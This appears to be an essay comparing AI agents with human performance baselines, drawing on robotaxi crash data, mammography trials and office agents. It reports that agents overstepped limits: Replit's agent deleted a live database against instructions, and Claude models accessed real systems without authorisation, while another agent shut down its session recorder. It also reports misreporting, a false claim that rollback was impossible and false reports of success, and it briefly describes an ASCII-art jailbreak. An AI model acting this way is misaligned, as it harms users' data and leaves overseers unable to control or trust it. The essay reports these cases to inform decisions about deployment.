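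Ord also noticed that people's success rate in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict, possibly because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. If this pattern holds more widely, an agent that matches a person on ten-minute tasks may still succeed much less often than that person on tasks that take a day.

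## Which human performance to compare an agent with

An agent can do better than the average clerk, worse than a careful one and much worse than two clerks who check each other's work. Whether it is "better than a human" depends on the baseline, which is the performance against which people judge it. Suppose an airline's refund agent sends out the wrong sum in 1.5% of cases, and the airline has measured the alternatives on the same kind of refund:

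| Baseline | Wrong refunds sent out | Does the agent do at least as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfection | 0% | No |
| Average clerk, counting tired and careless ones | 2% | Yes |
| Careful and competent clerk | 1% | No |
| The airline's best clerk | 0.5% | No |
| Average clerk whose colleague checks every refund | 0.2% | No |
| Nobody, as at night, when customers wait until morning | None, but no correct ones either | Depends on the cost of waiting |

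All of these answers are correct at the same time.

### Six baselines

Faults in hardware and software prevent a whole agent from being perfect, but a company can still require perfection from a small part that follows an exact rule, such as a cap on the size of refunds. Some tasks can't be done perfectly even in principle. In breast cancer screening, for example, some of the tumours found between appointments were not yet visible on the woman's last scan, so even an ideal reader would have missed them.

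The average person is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a few very bad performers can make the average much worse than what most people achieve. If five of 100 drivers who cover the same distance cause half of all the crashes, the other 95 crash 47% less often than the average. A car that crashes 20% less often than the average would still crash about 50% more often than those 95. It would reduce crashes if it replaced drivers at random, but increase them if only the good drivers switched to it.

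A careful and competent person has ordinary skill and is sober, rested and paying attention. This baseline describes conduct, so people can apply it to a single event as well as to a crash rate. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it drove to the kerb. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) comments that a human driver would probably have stopped. The robotaxi's driving in this event fell short of the baseline, however good its overall crash rate might be.

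An expert is a sensible baseline when an expert would otherwise do the work. Epoch AI, for example, judged models by the standard it sets for its own staff, since its staff were the alternative. An expert baseline makes less sense for a family with a simple tax question and no money for an adviser, because an agent that is worse than an adviser may still be better than the family's own guess.

An agent should often be compared with a whole human process, including its checks, tools and time for corrections. An airline that replaces a clerk and a checking colleague with one agent should compare the agent with the two of them working together. It needs to measure the process as people actually carry it out, because checks may leave many errors uncorrected. The airline crews that Dismukes and Berman observed had two pilots and long checklists, but corrected only 18% of their deviations from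 procedure.

The last baseline is what would happen without the agent, which is close to Mollick's question about the best available human. Sometimes the alternative is no service. Nobody reads the airline's messages at 3 a.m., so an agent that answers most of them correctly may be an improvement even if it is worse than every clerk. But an agent can also be worse than no service, because a passenger it wrongly turns down at night may give up on money they would have received by waiting until morning. And if the alternative is no service only because the company dismissed its clerks, the fair comparison is still with those clerks.

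### Waymo's cars against all local drivers

Driving offers the fullest comparison between machines and people, because the authorities have counted crashes and miles for decades. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and publishes the results on its website.

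The human figures come from police records, and several adjustments bring them closer to what Waymo's cars do:

- Place: they cover only the counties where Waymo operates, and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
- Road type: they leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and count only passenger vehicles.
- Unreported crashes: a federal estimate is that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for these.

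In the last adjustment, Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by almost half. Waymo's cars then have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they would still have about 74% fewer without this adjustment.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
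| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The table counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population. Across the US in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the human figure for crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

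The figures for serious injuries imply about three such crashes for Waymo, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could have affected a count that small, but even nine crashes would have been 84% fewer than the human figure. The count could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and lists the crash as "unknown" if it can't get one in time.

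Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on how often the humans crash as well as how often its own cars do. In San Francisco, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below the human rate of 6.71. In Phoenix, its cars did slightly better, at 0.56, but that was only 71% below the human rate of 1.95.

The comparison also depends on the type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. The gap was much smaller for rear-end crashes, where human drivers would have had about 169 and Waymo had 88. Waymo's 88 include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, because the comparison ignores fault.

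The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate in the same areas and years. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

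This method probably favours the human drivers slightly, because people don't report every crash that a reasonable person would. The results also varied by city. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where inconsistent police reporting may have affected the data. Waymo's own figures, however, show an especially large advantage in injury crashes in San Francisco, so the choice of outcome can reverse the ranking of cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the good overall result.

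### The critics' objections

Streetsblog NYC welcomes cars that are safer than people but considers the human standard far too low. The average human crash rate includes impaired drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. It adds that nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk, so a crash rate for sober drivers can't be calculated in the same way. When Waymo tests how its software avoids collisions, it uses a stricter baseline, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company had already rejected a comparison with only "drivers at their worst".

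The size of the gap partly answers the objection. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human average, so careful drivers would have to crash between five and six times less often than average to match it. Some may, but sobriety alone would have to make a very large difference for sober drivers in general to match it.

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with people driving for Uber in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers', but Cruise's was significantly higher, so one company's record can't establish that driverless cars in general are safe. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles at the time, and it now argues that public data are too poor for a comparison with professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

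The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that Waymo's cars are much newer than the average car on the road, and newer cars are safer whoever drives them (Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*). An insurance study covering about 25 million miles tested this, using data that Waymo supplied. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than human drivers of cars built between 2018 and 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference, at least in insurance claims.

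Many driverless cars also have nobody inside who could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes it compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

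Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that airbags open whether or not a car is empty. This is a good reply because airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Jang measures how severe crashes are once they happen, so empty cars don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Empty cars do make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than they would if every car carried a passenger.

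Even "towed" can mean different things for driverless and human-driven cars. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow truck and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the driverless car is usually the one hit while standing still. Companies send a truck when a car can't resume driving by itself, even if it is barely damaged. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash would therefore exaggerate the severity of driverless crashes.

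The record also has limits that no adjustment can remove. It pools all versions of Waymo's software, so it doesn't measure the safety of the newest one. The cars can ask a person at a remote centre for advice in unusual situations, so the record measures their safety with human help available. Jang points out that only a few companies publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, IIHS's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than people "on a limited scale", but warns that data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

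The comparison also assumes that each robotaxi trip replaces a trip by car. If the passenger would have taken a train, the trip adds a small risk of a crash and removes none. Whether robotaxis reduce the total number of injury crashes therefore depends on the share of their miles that replace human driving. At the rates in the table, the total falls as long as this share is above about 18%. Waymo argues that its service could raise the number of crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80%, but the increase in total driving is the wrong measure.

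### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo includes deaths in its category for serious injuries but doesn't report them separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At Vance's figure of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had between two and three fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, they would still have a 7% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, so even a record without deaths would narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

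About 300 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out a fatal crash rate above that of human drivers, according to the rule of three and Koopman's calculation. A single fatal crash, even one caused by another driver, would raise the required distance to about 470 million miles. Showing that the cars are at least twice as safe as human drivers would take 600 million miles without a fatal crash. The national rate is also a crude baseline for these cars, because it includes motorways, rural roads and old cars.

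Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it covers only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, and a driverless car might cause other kinds.

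### Britain's "careful and competent" standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a baseline in law. The government must publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles. Officials will use the principles to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself.

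The legal commissions that prepared the reform had considered three standards. A vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to their consultation wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it.

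The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the principles. It explains that the average driver may have the necessary skills without always taking care, and that the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. Critics told the department that even careful and competent was an unambitious standard for machines. The department answered that nobody had defined a higher one in a way that officials could measure, and that a stricter rule could delay the benefits. (Whether machines should have to do better than people at all is a separate question about deployment.)

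The draft defines the standard by how vehicles behave instead of by their crash rates. Among other things, its ten principles require vehicles to obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and stay within the limits of their design. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. Waymo's comparison with all local drivers would not meet that condition.

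The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Officials must decide on a vehicle before it is in wide use, when it has driven too few miles to give a reliable crash rate. Human crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

Behaviour is easier to test in advance, but the approach depends on the department's assumption that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will also be as safe as them. A vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still make a mistake that no examiner had thought of, as the Cruise robotaxi did. The Act therefore also requires the government to monitor vehicles in use and report on their safety every year.

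The phrase "competent and careful driver" can be interpreted in different ways. A United Nations regulation expected to take effect in early 2027 also uses this standard. For one type of automated system, the Dutch vehicle authority interprets it as a near-expert, someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in the department's workshops found the phrase ambiguous, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average.

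### Two radiologists against radiologists with AI

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this process or to one that used AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The AI sorted the scans into those for one radiologist to read and those for two, and it helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared two radiologists with one or two radiologists aided by an AI.

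| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The team with AI found significantly more of the cancers without raising more false alarms. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the same trial also showed that radiologists had 44% less reading work.

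The 12% drop in cancers between screenings is less certain. ecancer reported it as an effect of the AI, but the true change could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more cancers, so the drop was not statistically significant. The difference was about 11 cases among 53,000 women. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI process was not much worse, with 20% more of these cancers as the limit. It achieved this, because the upper end of the range, 18%, was below that limit.

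This comparison is much more demanding than one with a single average radiologist, because the baseline process had a built-in second check. The AI process matched or beat it on every outcome in the table. But the trial doesn't show that the AI would do as well without a radiologist. A hospital that removed the last human reader would need a new trial of that process.

The result also depends on what is available locally. Where there is only one radiologist, the relevant baseline is a single reader, and where there is none, it may be no screening. An AI working alone might be better than no screening, but it could also harm healthy women with false alarms that nobody can follow up.

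### Three older rules for new systems

Engineers had to choose baselines for trains and factories long before AI agents existed. Three of their rules are still in use, and a machine can meet one but fail another.

The French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall") requires a new transport system to carry no more total risk than a comparable existing one. "Overall" allows trade-offs, so a new train may injure more people with its doors if it prevents at least as much harm by avoiding collisions. The existing system includes its signals, staff and checks, so the rule is similar to using a whole human process as the baseline. The rule also gets stricter with time, because once driverless taxis are the existing system, the next model has to match them instead of human drivers.

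The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, limits the added risk from a new technical system without reference to the existing one. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of older children and young teenagers, which it sets at two in 10,000 per year. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of this to a person's risk, or one death per 100,000 people per year. The aim is that nobody's everyday risk of dying should increase noticeably.

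Human driving fails this test. At one death per 100 million miles, someone who travels 10,000 miles a year has an annual risk of death of roughly one in 10,000, ten times the limit. A robotaxi as safe as the average American driver would therefore pass the French rule but fail the German one, which would require about 90% fewer deaths per mile. Waymo's record on serious injuries suggests this may be possible, but its cars haven't driven enough miles to prove it.

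In Britain, whoever creates a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must take every safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Some risks are unacceptable however hard they are to reduce. Below that level, the rule sets no numerical target and no human baseline, so a company can't stop reducing risk just because its machine is safer than people. If a $50 sensor would prevent a tenth of a robotaxi's remaining injury crashes, the operator should fit it, even if the car is already far safer than any human driver.

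These rules are about physical harm, but the reasoning behind ALARP also applies to office work. The refund agent described at the start, with an error rate of 1.5%, does better than the average clerk. If a few lines of code could halve its errors, that would be a poor reason to leave them out. Applying ALARP is difficult because someone has to estimate what each error costs and how many errors each measure would prevent, and that is usually the company paying for the measures.

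### How well AI evaluations measure people

Police have recorded millions of crashes, but most tests of AI agents measure human performance on a much smaller scale, if at all. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language models had overtaken people on well-known tests. It found many problems that favoured the models or made the comparison unfair, and concluded that neither these claims nor the opposite claim, that people were still better, had proper support. Models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't make the measurements of human performance more reliable.

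Sample size is the easiest problem to quantify. Suppose ten people each attempt a task once and seven succeed. The true human success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. On this evidence, an agent that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds nine times in ten could both be at human level.

The choice of participants matters as much as their number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This is a reasonable baseline for general abilities but would be a poor one for the refund agent, because the airline employs trained clerks, who know the refund rules better than the average educated adult.

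To measure human performance, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and paid them £15 an hour. They each answered about 18 questions in 53 minutes, or one every three minutes. The researchers took more care than many do by choosing people with fact-checking experience, disabling copying and pasting, reviewing the answers by hand and excluding participants who failed an attention check.

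Even so, the results reflect the conditions participants worked under. Three minutes may be enough for a simple question but far too little for a hard one. Participants could also use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the baseline partly measures people working with AI. That may be realistic for office work in 2026, but it doesn't show what people can do alone.

Unequal time probably distorts comparisons more than boredom does. In HEART, the method for estimating human error, a shortage of time raises the estimated error rate far more than low morale does. If an agent can work on a question for as long as it needs while people have three minutes, a large part of the agent's lead may come from the extra time. Comparisons can also be biased in people's favor. Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, for example, uses only questions that some model had got wrong.

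Readers can judge these effects only if developers describe how they tested people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Developers should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. If they didn't test people, they should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical.

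An airline can make this comparison more easily than most researchers, because it already has the clerks and the refund requests. It could have the agent and the clerks process a random sample of past requests with the usual tools, time and checks. Two senior colleagues could then mark the results without knowing whether the agent or a clerk had produced them. The airline would learn more about its own choice from a few hundred requests than from any published "human level".

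## From error rates to a decision about deployment

Suppose the airline finds that its agent and its clerks each get 1% of refunds wrong. One may still be more acceptable than the other, because their mistakes can differ in how much harm they do, how soon anyone notices and who has to pay. Some of these differences favour the agent.

### Mistakes in unexpected places

Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and usually knows that calculus is a weak spot. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models are different, because their mistakes seem to come at random instead of clustering around hard topics, and they sound just as confident when they are wrong. Existing safeguards suit the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless after too long on one task, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery. An airline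 supervisor who rechecks only complicated group bookings, where clerks tend to make mistakes, could miss an AI agent's mistake on a simple one-way ticket.

*HumanVQA* (2026) supports part of this. It compares people and models on questions about pictures, including 518 that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all got 261 of these right. At least one model got each of the other 257 wrong, but only two questions were missed by nine or more models. One model can therefore fail on a question that is easy for people while another gets it right, which makes it hard to predict where a given model will fail.

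The mistakes do follow patterns, though. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at visual tasks by cause: 53% came from misperceiving the picture, 41% from failing to infer something it implied, and only 5% from errors in abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. On reasoning puzzles, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's. Schneier and Sanders were probably wrong that the mistakes don't cluster, or their claim is now out of date. They still seem right that some of the clusters are in places where a human supervisor wouldn't look first.

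People judge an AI's implausible mistakes more harshly than its plausible ones. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI that missed nobody an average rating of 95.0. The rating fell to 66.2 when the AI's misses were plausible and to 53.0 when they were implausible. Although a train does the same damage in either case, the extra penalty makes sense if an implausible miss is evidence that the AI will also fail in other ways that the test didn't cover.

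Unusual mistakes can also be an advantage when a person and a machine check each other. In *HumanVQA*, all eleven models correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the people got right. But the person also has to check the cases that look easy.

### Severity

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent did this during a freeze on changes and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, but someone who believed the agent might have given up.

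Replit's agent deleted a live database despite being told to change nothing. Most engineers would have obeyed that instruction, but one with the same access could have deleted the database too, so some of the blame belongs to whoever gave the agent access to live data. Replit responded by improving its rollback system, developing a mode in which the agent can only plan, and automatically separating test databases from live ones, which would also protect against a careless person.

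Anthropic published an assessment of more serious incidents in September 2026. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack a system, and it found no attempt to conceal anything.

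The incidents involved seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million gives a tiny error rate, but it is meaningless because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so offered no opportunity for this error. When Anthropic simulated the situation, the worst of the models took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how well these results apply to real systems. An agent can have a low average error rate and still be likely to fail in one rare situation.

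Agents can also do harm during tasks that are scored as successes. An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions by agents, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent took the action without acknowledging any risk. One agent shut down the process that was recording its session, and the task was still scored as solved. The audit covered only agents, so it doesn't show whether people would have done less damage.

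### Errors nobody notices

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure invisible if the user doesn't catch it or react to it. The user may even thank the AI for a wrong answer. Agents make such failures more likely when they report success on tasks they failed, whereas a clerk who couldn't process a refund would usually tell someone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines a test in which agents carry out tasks in personal apps and a database shows whether they succeeded. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, the agent wrongly reported success in 75.8% of failures.

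People who review an AI's work also miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest.

Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a real product, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, a very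 high rate. The bias could be stronger with a better system, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Human review can also work well. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, although omissions may be harder to spot than wrong statements. Many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. But people may check less often than they say, and they can miss mistakes when they do check.

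The type of work also matters. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, software agents overlooked their own mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests exposed the mistakes. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because they got much less feedback on whether a fix had worked. People often miss human errors too, as the airline crews did, so a company should measure how many of its agent's errors and its staff's errors go unnoticed.

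### One mistake in many copies

Suppose an airline with 1,000 clerks changes its refund rules, and each clerk has a 1% chance of misreading the new version. About ten clerks will get it wrong, and if each handles 50 refunds a day, about 500 refunds a day are at risk. If 1,000 copies of one agent do the work instead, with a 1% chance that they all misread the rule, the average number of refunds at risk is the same, but on a given day either none or all 50,000 are at risk. The clerks may also notice the problem sooner, because those who misread the rule will disagree with their colleagues.

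Driver licensing assumes a mixed population of drivers. Koopman illustrates this in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* with a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. People accept young drivers partly because they are a small share of traffic, they mature, and others compensate for their mistakes. A whole fleet that drove like them could make the roads much more dangerous, even if no individual car had an identifiable defect.

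When copies of an AI share a mistake, they can also share its correction. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI that examined 247 students about their programming exercises. No person reviewed a grade before the system recorded it, but students could appeal to teaching assistants. Of 23 appeals, 13 came from one recurring error, which the staff corrected for every affected student. With several human examiners, finding everyone affected by the same misunderstanding could have taken much longer. However, this method depends on students appealing, and they rarely do so when a mistake raises their grade.

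### Deliberate manipulation

An agent's error rate in normal use can be a poor guide to how it performs when someone is trying to make it fail. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, measure reliability under natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves one in 1,000 fraudulent requests. If the outcomes are independent, someone who submits 3,000 varied requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). They can then reuse the wording that worked, possibly against every copy of the agent. A clerk would probably become suspicious long before the 3,000th attempt.

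People also fall for fraud, and Schneier and Sanders note that some of the best tricks for manipulating models resemble those people use on one another, such as pretending to be someone else. Other tricks wouldn't fool a person. For example, researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of text characters. An airline can't train its agent against every such trick, but it can use ordinary software to limit the number of requests per customer and the size of each refund, however the requests are worded.

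### Who answers for the harm

An airline can retrain or dismiss a careless clerk, but it can't hold an agent responsible in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An agent whose supervisor approves 1,000 refunds an hour meets neither condition very well, even if the supervisor's name is on every approval.

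The usual reply is that the company remains responsible, as it often does when an employee makes a mistake. After the database deletion, Replit's chief executive called it "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV. Lemkin got this response partly because he knew what had happened and could make it public. A customer who never finds out that an agent miscalculated their refund cannot complain about it. Existing penalties may also need to change. Koopman notes that driving-licence points are complicated to apply to a fleet of cars that all have, in effect, the same driver.

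Accountability seems to matter to people for reasons other than accuracy. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. If they wanted human involvement mainly to catch errors, their preference for it should have grown with the AI's error rate. Instead, human involvement had an advantage of 28.5 percentage points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. How much people valued a right to appeal also hardly depended on the error rate. These results give an employer no reason to expect that lower error rates will make applicants content with an AI that decides alone.

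### What machines do better

An agent doesn't get tired, so it avoids the extra errors that people make at night. Schneier and Sanders suggest checking an agent by asking it the same question many times in different wordings, which no person would put up with. But agents have other weaknesses on long tasks. For example, some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle.

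With complete logs, a developer can search everything an agent has done for a known problem. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, which no employer could do for its staff's past work. But reviewers can still misread logs. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning in its July report. The model's repeated statements that everything was a simulation would also have led one of Anthropic's new monitors to miss the worst incident.

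A developer can correct every copy of an agent at once with an update, whereas an employer has to retrain each person. But the update may introduce new faults, as Koopman warns about robotaxis, so companies need to repeat at least some tests after each update.

### Whether machines should have to be safer than people

In surveys, people demand more of machines than of other people. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, surveyed about 1,000 people in China and South Korea on whether they would accept various levels of road risk, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. Half were asked about human-driven cars and half about self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars in terms of deaths.

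The absolute limits were far stricter than the actual risks. Half of the Korean participants would accept one death per 100,000 people a year from human drivers, but the real rate was more than eight times as high. A government that applied these limits would have to ban driving. The ratio between the limits for self-driving and human-driven cars is more informative, though it still measures what people say in a survey rather than how they behave once self-driving taxis are available.

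In another study, 292 Chinese students read about either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each with the average safety of all human drivers. Those who read about the car were less willing to accept the risk, because they trusted the car less, not because it frightened them more. Perhaps they didn't fully believe the safety figure. If so, it is reasonable to demand extra safety as a margin for uncertainty. Koopman made this argument in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, suggesting a standard of ten times human safety because tests may miss strange situations on the road.

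Another argument is that it matters who bears the risk, since pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to be exposed to robotaxis. In his later essay, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public would reject this, and thinks they would have good reason to. On crash rate, he asks only that the cars do no worse than comparable human drivers, but he adds separate requirements and doesn't let a good average compensate for failing one of them. For example, cars should not shift risk onto pedestrians or break traffic rules without justification.

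The case against a much stricter standard is that delay also leads to deaths. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the research organisation RAND, argued that regulators should allow driverless cars once they are safer than the average driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long term, and in most of them over the short term.

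| | Introduced early | Introduced late |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10% better at first, about 90% better by 2035 | Nearly perfect from the start |
| Years until they cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The model assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more miles on public roads. If developers could improve them just as fast in simulation or in small trials, waiting would cost fewer lives. It also counts total deaths, regardless of who dies, so it doesn't address Koopman's objection. Kalra acknowledges that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and that the right standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse led a company developing self-driving vehicles at the time, but RAND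 states that this did not influence the report.)

RAND's argument is strong against demanding near-perfection, but weaker against demanding a moderate margin of safety. Waymo's cars already have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, which makes them more than five times as safe by that measure. For injuries, at least, Waymo has roughly met the standard survey respondents asked for, without waiting until 2040.

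Delaying deployment also has different consequences for an office agent. An airline can run its agent on real refund requests without letting it send any money, and improve it by comparing its decisions with the clerks'. Customers bear no extra risk while the agent learns, and a delay usually means lost time and money for the airline rather than lost lives.

### Invoices: an expected-loss comparison

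A company can combine error rates, detection and severity by calculating its expected loss:

expected loss = number of fields × error rate × share of errors nobody notices × cost of an unnoticed error

Suppose a company has to copy 100,000 invoice fields into its accounts. People get 0.29% of fields wrong, the average for single data entry. The other figures are assumptions. The agent gets 0.20% of fields wrong, and 60% of its errors go unnoticed because they look plausible, compared with 30% of people's errors. Each unnoticed error costs $50.

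| | People | Agent (assumed) | Agent with a checker (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.29% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Errors | 290 | 200 | 200 |
| Share nobody notices | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Unnoticed errors | 87 | 120 | 60 |
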